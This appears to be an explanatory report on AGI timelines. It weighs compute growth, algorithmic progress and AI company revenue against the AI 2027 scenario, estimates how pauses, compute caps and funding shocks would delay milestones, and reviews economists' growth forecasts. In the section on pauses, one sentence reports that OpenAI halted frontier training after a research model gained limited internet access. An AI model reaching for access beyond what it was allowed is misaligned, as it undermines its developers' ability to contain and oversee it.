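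*AI 2027* has larger training runs. Its leading company finishes training Agent-1 in February 2026 with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eight times as many as Grok 4, and Agent-2 in March 2027 with 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>. If real training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach Agent-2's size around October 2027, about seven months later than in the scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, they judged that compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest run. They guessed that no company had used more compute for a single run than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, which came out a year earlier.

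A shortage of large sites doesn't seem to be the reason. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and used 300 megawatts. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. One of the largest sites, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the power of about 700,000 H100s. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training uses 40% of that, as Dean assumed, the site could train Agent-1 in

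4 × 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (700,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 14 million seconds

or about five and a half months. Companies with such sites have either trained larger models without announcing it or found better uses for the chips.

*AI 2027* also has the leading company move chips from training to research. In Dean's forecast, experiments use 6% of the company's compute in 2026 and 35% by the end of 2027, while the share for final training runs falls from 40% to 20%. The company's total compute also grows, so compute for experiments rises about 22-fold and compute for final training runs only about twofold. A company can make this change within months, without waiting for a new factory. So if AGI comes early, the estimate of experiment compute may have to change a lot, even if the estimate of total compute does not.

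### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ho and Whitfill put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1 a year, continuously compounded, so efficiency triples each year (0.48 orders of magnitude). Kwa assumed that it grows fivefold each year (0.70 orders of magnitude).

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use. Suppose benchmark scores rose in a year by the amount that a 15-fold increase in effective compute would predict. If training compute grew fivefold, algorithms must have become three times as efficient. But if Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that the largest runs stopped growing for a year, algorithms, better data and more training after the main run must together account for the whole 15-fold gain.

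Estimates based on falling prices are much higher, but they reflect more than better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins contribute to this, as does training small models to imitate large ones. Even if a small model can imitate frontier models cheaply, a company may not be able to advance the frontier as cheaply.

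Researchers also disagree about how much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, so part of what looks like better algorithms may come from using more compute. Davidson thinks some algorithms may work only at larger scales. If much of the past gain depended on scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. Benchmark scores kept rising during 2025, which is evidence against strong dependence on scale, but only if the largest runs did stop growing that year.

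### AGI at 10,000 times today's effective compute

Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. Nobody knows the true requirement, and this number is only for illustration. Gains from compute and algorithms add when measured in orders of magnitude, so with compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the wait is

4 ÷ (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 3.4 years

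which puts AGI in spring 2030. The table shows what algorithms would have to do for it to come sooner.

| AGI arrives in | Compute adds each year | Algorithms must add each year | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 years | 0.70 | 0.48 | 3-fold | The same |
| 2 years | 0.70 | 1.30 | 20-fold | 2.7 times as fast |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 3.30 | 2,000-fold | 6.9 times as fast |
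| 1 year, with compute growing twice as fast | 1.40 | 2.60 | 400-fold | 5.5 times as fast |

Even if compute grew at twice its usual rate, most of the progress would still have to come from algorithms. Training compute would also have to increase 25-fold in a year when the world's chip stock grows about 2.6-fold. A company might manage that once by devoting far more of its chips to a single training run, but it would then have fewer for experiments.

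If Kwa's fivefold figure is right, AGI within a year would still require a 2,000-fold gain from algorithms, but that would be 4.7 times the old rate instead of 6.9 times. The required jump is larger if part of the old gain came from scale. For example, if half of the 0.48 orders of magnitude a year appeared only because training runs were growing, new ideas contributed 0.24. Compute and the gains that come with scale would then add 0.94 over the next year, leaving 3.06 for new ideas, almost 13 times their old rate. Extra chips would also help more than the table suggests, because each increase in compute would also improve efficiency.

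*AI 2027* gets its early date from faster algorithmic progress. Dean's forecast has AI making research 4 times as fast in the first quarter of 2027, 10 times in the second and 50 times in the third. Without that speedup, algorithms add about 0.12 orders of magnitude a quarter. With it, they would add 0.5, 1.2 and 6.0, enough to cover all four orders of magnitude by about the middle of the third quarter. Training compute only doubles between March and December, which adds 0.3 orders of magnitude.

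### Could algorithms improve seven times as fast?

Cotra's calculation from METR's report implied that algorithms at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast as before. At 2.5 times the old rate, they would add 1.19 orders of magnitude a year. Together with growth in compute, that shortens the wait in the example to 2.1 years, until about January 2029. For AGI to arrive in one year, algorithms would have to improve at an average of 6.9 times the old rate. If the rate started at 2.5 times and grew exponentially, it would reach about 15 times by the end of the year.

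By the square-root rule that Cotra used, and with experiment compute on trend, making algorithms improve 6.9 times as fast takes 6.9<sup>2</sup>, or about 48 times, as much research labour. Moving chips to experiments makes this easier. In Dean's forecast, experiments get an average of about 25% of the company's compute during 2027, four times their share in 2026. The required labour then falls to

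48 ÷ 4 = 12 times

This matches the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. If their reports were right and Anthropic moved that many chips, it might reach the required speed without better AI. But the staff probably overestimated the uplift. A company improving its algorithms 2,000-fold in a year would also use up the easy ideas quickly, so it would need more labour than this uplift provides.

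AI labour going into research is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. That can't last long, since doubling every month for a year would mean a 4,096-fold increase. Research output may also grow more slowly than usage, because the hundredth agent may contribute much less than the first.

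AGI could also come early if it needs less than 10,000 times today's effective compute. At the old rates, a company's effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, so if AGI needed only that much, it would arrive in a year without any acceleration. If AGI needed a hundredfold increase, algorithms would have to improve 20-fold in the year, or 2.7 times as fast as before. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already be close to that speed.

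The more uncertain an estimate was to begin with, the more it should change. Suppose a forecaster starts with the figures above and then learns that AGI will arrive in exactly one year. The old figures fall 2.8 orders of magnitude short. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the forecaster should divide this shortfall among the estimates in proportion to the square of each one's uncertainty.

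| Estimate, in orders of magnitude | Before | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute AGI needs | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Gain from algorithms in the year | 0.48 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Gain from compute in the year | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The uncertainties are invented, but any reasonable values would barely change the compute estimate, because chip supply is much easier to forecast than the other two. Someone who learned that AGI was a year away should therefore conclude that algorithms were about to improve much faster and that AGI had been closer than it seemed.

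### Revenue compared with "AI 2027"

Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November. The company's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.555 billion in the second and $1.382 billion a year earlier.

However, quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% to 47% in the next quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If each rate lasted a year, revenue would grow 4.6-fold at the newer rate and 36-fold at the older one. Price cuts and discounts caused part of the slowdown, reducing revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, although customers were using more AI.

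Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue converted to a yearly figure, reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). By November it was $81 billion, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge in a single month. That fits the quarterly results: third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the run rate probably grew little in August and September before jumping in October. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow.

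OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies may count revenue differently, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller than it looks.

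| Year | Dean's forecast for the leading company | Actual or projected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14 billion | OpenAI: $13.07 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic: $33.2 billion in nine months, and about $53 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches its $81 billion run rate |
| 2027 | $140 billion | OpenAI: $105 billion projected |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from audited accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The 2027 projection comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), which calls it unverified.

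Dean expected the leading company to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed that by July. Anthropic's run rate now needs to grow only about 2.3-fold a year for the company to earn $140 billion in 2027. But in August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Companies have evidently earned more from a given level of AI than they do in the scenario, so revenue is a less reliable measure of how close AGI is.

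### What would AGI earn?

Lifland and colleagues' rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic grew tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold between reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue and early 2026. Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year by the end of that period. The next table starts from Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion, uses both companies' growth rates, and assumes the ECI gains 15 points in a normal year.

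| ECI points gained before AGI | Revenue at tenfold per 15 points | Revenue at 3.4-fold per 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $810 billion | $275 billion |
| 30 | $8.1 trillion | $940 billion |
| 45 | $81 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

If progress continues at twice the old pace, as METR's estimate suggests, the index gains 30 points in a year. Under the rule, Anthropic would then be earning $8.1 trillion a year by late 2027, more than a quarter of current US GDP.

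The earlier example gives an even less believable figure. If 15 points correspond to a year's growth in effective compute at the old rates, a 10,000-fold increase corresponds to about 51 points. Revenue would then grow about 2,500-fold, to $200 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. The rule gives this result whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040, because it depends on index points, not time. So the figure doesn't by itself show that the early date is wrong. Either the rule fails well before AGI, or AGI requires fewer than 51 points.

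Even $8.1 trillion would require a huge increase in what each chip earns. Dean's forecast gives the leading company up to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If all of them served customers all year, each would have to bring in

$8.1 trillion ÷ (20 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $46 an hour

An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in the spring. Todd argues that the price could approach $50 an hour, a typical white-collar wage in the US, if AI could fully replace a remote worker. On his argument, $46 an hour is conceivable. But in *AI 2027* the company uses only 13% of its compute for customers by late 2027, because its own research is worth more to it, so each chip serving customers would have to earn about $350 an hour.

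### Does slow revenue growth mean the date is wrong?

If Anthropic's revenue only doubled or tripled in 2027, that could be because revenue lags behind capability. Customers need time to reorganise their work around a new system and to trust it. Competition forces prices down, as it may already have done in the third quarter. A company that has automated its research may also use its chips to run AI researchers instead of serving customers, or delay releasing its best model.

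*AI 2027* assumes that revenue lags far behind AI capabilities. Dean's forecast has revenue growing from $45 billion to $140 billion in the year that AI becomes superintelligent. By the tenfold rule, that increase corresponds to only about seven ECI points, or half a year of normal progress. Disappointing revenue in 2027 would therefore be consistent with the scenario.

The other explanation is that AI isn't as close to AGI as the forecasts say. Benchmarks can overstate how useful a system is, and a business that could replace a $100,000 employee with a $10,000 AI has a strong reason to do so quickly. OpenAI seems to expect much slower revenue growth than the tenfold rule implies. If its run rate grew steadily from $50 billion in November and produced $105 billion in revenue over 2027, it would be growing about 3.5-fold a year. Under the rule, that corresponds to roughly eight ECI points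 a year, about half the usual rate. But 3.5-fold is also close to OpenAI's past growth, so the projection may show only that the rule never fit OpenAI.

The first explanation seems better for a gap of a few months, and the second becomes more likely the longer the gap lasts. A company might well reserve its best AI for research for half a year. It's harder to see why it would do so for two years while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, unless it could keep raising money without showing much income from them.

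Compute prices could help separate the two sooner. If AI researchers were about to produce AGI, their employers should be willing to pay far more than $2 an hour to rent another chip, whether or not customers had adopted the technology. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 and the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute are consistent with this, but an ordinary shortage would also explain them. If prices went back to falling by 30% a year in 2027 while revenue grew only two- or threefold, that would be stronger evidence, and AGI would probably not be close.

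## How far would a pause, a chip shortage or a fall in investment move the date?

Published estimates of how long a slowdown would delay AI milestones range from two days to decades. The delay depends mostly on how far away the milestone is and on whether the slowdown affects research as well as training.

### Slower growth in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what would happen to METR's time horizons if companies could no longer increase their computing power as fast. They assumed that time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only through experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. If training compute and experiment compute both grow in step with a company's total research compute, then

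growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons.

They estimated *c* from OpenAI's history between 2018 and 2025, then applied it to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% success is delayed by seven years, because it was further away and more of the compute growth needed to reach it happens at the slower rate.

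The forecast requires that each doubling of compute multiply the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and his co-authors checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which contains models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

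These dates are already outdated. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week in November 2026. A one-month horizon is about four times as long, and at the recent pace those two doublings would take about seven months. It would then arrive in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins, so the slowdown would not delay it.

The recent pace also doesn't fit easily with the formula. Horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Unless experiment compute grew much faster, something the formula leaves out must have helped. If that was AI labour, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the study suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted a milder effect because more investment in algorithms would make up for part of any compute shortage.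 It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have.

### Why a near date moves less

A simple calculation shows how the same shortage affects near and distant dates. It assumes that a milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute, that training compute grows in line with the world's stock of AI chips, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. It also assumes that the stock is 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and that sales would normally grow 2.5-fold a year. The table compares two shocks that begin in January 2027.

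| Arrival without a shock | Delay if yearly chip sales stay at their 2026 level | Delay if no more chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| January 2029 | 9 months | 20 months |
| January 2035 | 4.7 years | 6.7 years |

Companies would normally have 64 million chips by the July 2027 milestone. With no deliveries they would still have 40 million, almost two-thirds of that number, a shortfall of log<sub>10</sub>(64 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.20 orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress adds 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, so it would make up the difference in about five months. By January 2035, however, companies would normally have about 1,600 times as many chips as they had when deliveries stopped.

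That trend is unlikely to last until 2035, so a forecaster who expects AGI that year has probably already allowed for some of the slowdown. The calculation also leaves out the experiments that companies couldn't run, and including them would lengthen every delay. But if algorithms were improving 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra's calculation suggests for Anthropic, the five-month delay would shrink to two months.

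### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and security. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

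The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research six weeks later. If research would have gone 6% faster with the new model than with the current one, the postponement sets progress back by 0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days.

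Other companies would keep working if the leading one paused. If a rival is two months behind, even a complete six-month pause would delay the first AGI by only two months.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That could matter more than the postponed run because it takes people away from capabilities research, but the AI Futures Project's figure covers only the run.

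OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Nobody seems to have modelled how this pause affected the date of AGI, but even if all research had stopped, OpenAI would have lost only about 11 days.

OpenAI had paused before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

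### What larger measures would do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout takeoff would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

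A two-week wait delays superintelligence more than a six-week postponement does because it applies to each new model, so the lost time adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. That is still far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

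Limiting computing power has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on developing more capable AI. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company begins with 64% of its compute in this category. If experiments shrink in the same proportion, and research output depends on experiment compute to the power 0.45 as in Greenblatt's model, output falls to

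(15 ÷ 64)<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 0.52

times its previous level. A year's research would then take almost two, which is consistent with their estimate. The cap would also leave less compute for training and for running AI researchers, but growth in the company's total supply of chips would offset some of this.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a cap on R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect later. This is because using a nine-month-old model is a much bigger handicap when AI is improving quickly. They think combining the two policies would work best.

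The effect of safety work on the date of AGI also depends on where the compute comes from. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. In that model, a company could therefore do more safety work without changing the date of AGI.

Even a strong rule could fail if it starts too late. On 8 December a California senator introduced SB 27, which would combine a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might cause a delay of a year or so, "quite optimistically". But Kokotajlo's median forecast for SAR is May 2027, a month after the rules would begin. The bill also exempts models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so companies might avoid it by using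 smaller models for their research.

If the United States stopped entirely, China would take about a year to catch up, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. China is four to eight months behind, but much of its progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms, so it would slow down too. The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could add years and potentially decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's proposal aims to delay superintelligence until 2040.

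*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic about the United States slowing down alone, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, that compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Chip export rules help preserve this advantage, so they could affect how long the United States can go slowly without losing its lead. They do little to delay the first AGI if an American company builds it, and nobody seems to have estimated their effect on the date.

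Changing a disputed assumption can move the date more than most of these policies would. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether gains on a test will carry over to real use. This delays TED-AI by 20 months, from June 2027 with the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes to February 2029.

### A fall in investment

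Both versions of that model assume that computing power grows at a constant rate of about 180% a year, which ronbodkin considers reasonable for about two years "absent a market crash". Mathis reported in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (October 2026) that investors were "pulling back funding" even though Wall Street still expected AI to transform the economy. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026).

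Falling share prices leave existing chips in place but make it harder to raise money for new data centres. This matters more now that the largest investors' capital spending has caught up with the cash their businesses bring in. If a site takes 18 months to go from financing to its first training run, a project that investors abandon in December 2026 would not have supplied any compute until June 2028. Losing it could therefore delay a milestone due in 2029 but not one due in 2027. If enough projects were cancelled to keep chip sales at their 2026 level, the earlier calculation gives a delay of up to nine months for a milestone due in January 2029.

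A crash could affect a company that rents compute on short contracts much sooner. Anthropic spent about half its compute budget on such contracts in the third quarter. If it could no longer afford them and had to halve its experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that its research output would fall to 73% of its previous level (0.5<sup>0.45</sup>). Six months of research would then take about eight. Anthropic could keep more compute for research by serving fewer customers, though that would cost it revenue. Rental prices would also probably fall in a crash, which would help any company that still had cash.

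A crash could also slow hiring. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% if staff numbers kept growing as before. If staff growth also halved, the cut would be 50%.

*How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026) raises the possibility that superintelligence is one to five years away if investment continues, but that investors won't pay for the compute it needs. Nobody seems to have estimated how likely this is or how long the delay would be.

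### Estimated delays

| Shock | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 | One-month time horizon at 50% success | 4 years | Whitfill and colleagues |
| The same | One-month time horizon at 80% success | 7 years | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Chip sales stay at their 2026 level | A milestone due in July 2027 | 6 weeks | Calculation above |
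| The same | A milestone due in January 2035 | 4.7 years | Calculation above |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | SAR | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
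| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| The United States slows down alone | Advanced AI anywhere | At most a year or so | AI Futures Project |
| International agreement | Advanced AI anywhere | Years, potentially decades | AI Futures Project |
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | AGI | No estimate | |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to alignment and related work | AGI | No estimate | |
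| Chip export rules | AGI | No estimate | |
| Fall in AI shares in late 2026 | AGI | No estimate | |

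## How do estimates of economic effects and risk change with an early date?

Even if AI could do nearly all cognitive work, it might not be widely used to do it. In the most detailed survey, economists who assumed very rapid AI progress forecast US growth only about one percentage point higher than they otherwise expected. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend more on the date than growth forecasts do, because the danger that worries the AI Futures Project begins inside a single AI company, even if the rest of the economy has not adopted its technology.

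### Economists' forecasts with and without rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, each participant forecast how the US economy would develop, then did so again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

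In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and does years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory, a capability TED-AI would not require. The scenario describes what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

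| Median forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58% | 55% | 54% |

The difference in economists' growth forecasts would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. To estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate, Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, which were 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. With about 270 million adults, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million.

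An economist who came to accept the AI Futures Project's dates would therefore revise a growth forecast only modestly. If a 14% chance of rapid progress goes with an overall forecast of 2.5% for the late 2040s, the forecast without rapid progress is about

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.3%

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% gives 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.3 ≈ 3.0%, an increase of half a percentage point. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but any forecaster whose two figures are this close would get a similar result.

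The uncertainty around these medians is large. Under rapid progress, economists' typical 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about dates, such as METR's report, would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

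The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations and data centres take years to build. An ageing population and trade wars may offset some of the gains. Some economists also thought that unrest, war or an AI catastrophe could reduce growth.

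Delays in adoption are a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, especially since the 2025–2029 average mostly covers years before the rapid scenario is complete. But by the late 2040s businesses would have had more than 15 years to adopt the technology, so delay is a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5% then. An economist who forecasts that rate has to believe that something will keep holding growth back.

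The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but people who agree to spend eight hours on a survey may be unusual in other ways. The survey also closed about eight months before METR's report on Anthropic.

### What the remaining tasks do to growth

Growth models differ far more than these medians do. Karger and colleagues cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. At 18%, output doubles about every four years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according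 to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The models differ mainly in how much work AI takes over. For a small change, a standard approximation is

productivity gain ≈ share of work that AI makes cheaper × average saving on that work

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This assumes that AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 14%, which raises productivity by 0.7% over ten years. His estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks AI can currently help with are either low in value or not yet possible to automate reliably. It therefore describes a different technology from the one the AI Futures Project expects. In Korinek's scenario, by contrast, machines substitute perfectly for labour, so no human task limits output, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

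Between these extremes, growth depends on how much the economy needs the work that AI can't do. The CES formula, used earlier for labour and compute in AI research, can also represent this. The table assumes that AI makes some tasks effectively free while people do the same amount of everything else. Tasks are complements at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and stronger complements at 0.25.

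| Share of work AI does | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

Output would rise further if people moved into the remaining tasks, as Kwa assumes when modeling AI research. But in the table, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest, so automating half the economy would not necessarily cause explosive growth.

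TED-AI would automate cognitive work, but might initially have few robots. According to the survey, about 20% of the US labour force has white-collar jobs. If those workers also produced 20% of output, making their work free would raise output by 25%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2.5% to nearly 5%, close to the AI experts' forecast. The true effect could be larger, because white-collar workers earn more than average and many nurses, teachers and managers counted in other categories also do cognitive work.

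This is also a one-time gain, unless AI keeps inventing better robots and production methods. In models that predict lasting acceleration, AI automates research as well as production, and each makes the other grow faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil can therefore doubt that AGI will arrive before 2029 and still expect enormous economic effects later.

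### Adoption at human speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a long delay between capability and economic effect. In "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, invention is building a better language model, innovation is turning it into a useful research tool for lawyers, and diffusion is persuading law firms to use the tool.

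A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the third much. A law firm still has to check the tool's reliability, decide who is liable for its errors, train its staff and change how it bills clients. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more after redesigning their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took decades.

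In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasted how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% to 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, but they still show why user numbers are a poor measure of economic effect. Productivity depends on the share of work that AI changes and how much it improves that work.

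Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. If so, companies must use AI in a profession before it can master the work. Reed makes a similar argument about data, but Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could outcompete people.

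According to the publisher O'Reilly's summary of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow much the same path as electricity, cars and the internet, at a pace set by adoption. But the comparison with electricity weakens as AI approaches TED-AI, which could, by definition, write the software that connects it to a company's systems, plan the reorganisation and train the staff. An electric motor can't do any of this. Entrepreneurs could also use TED-AI to start new firms, without having to change old ones. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, grants that benchmarks can overstate real-world usefulness and that adoption can be slow, but still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology.

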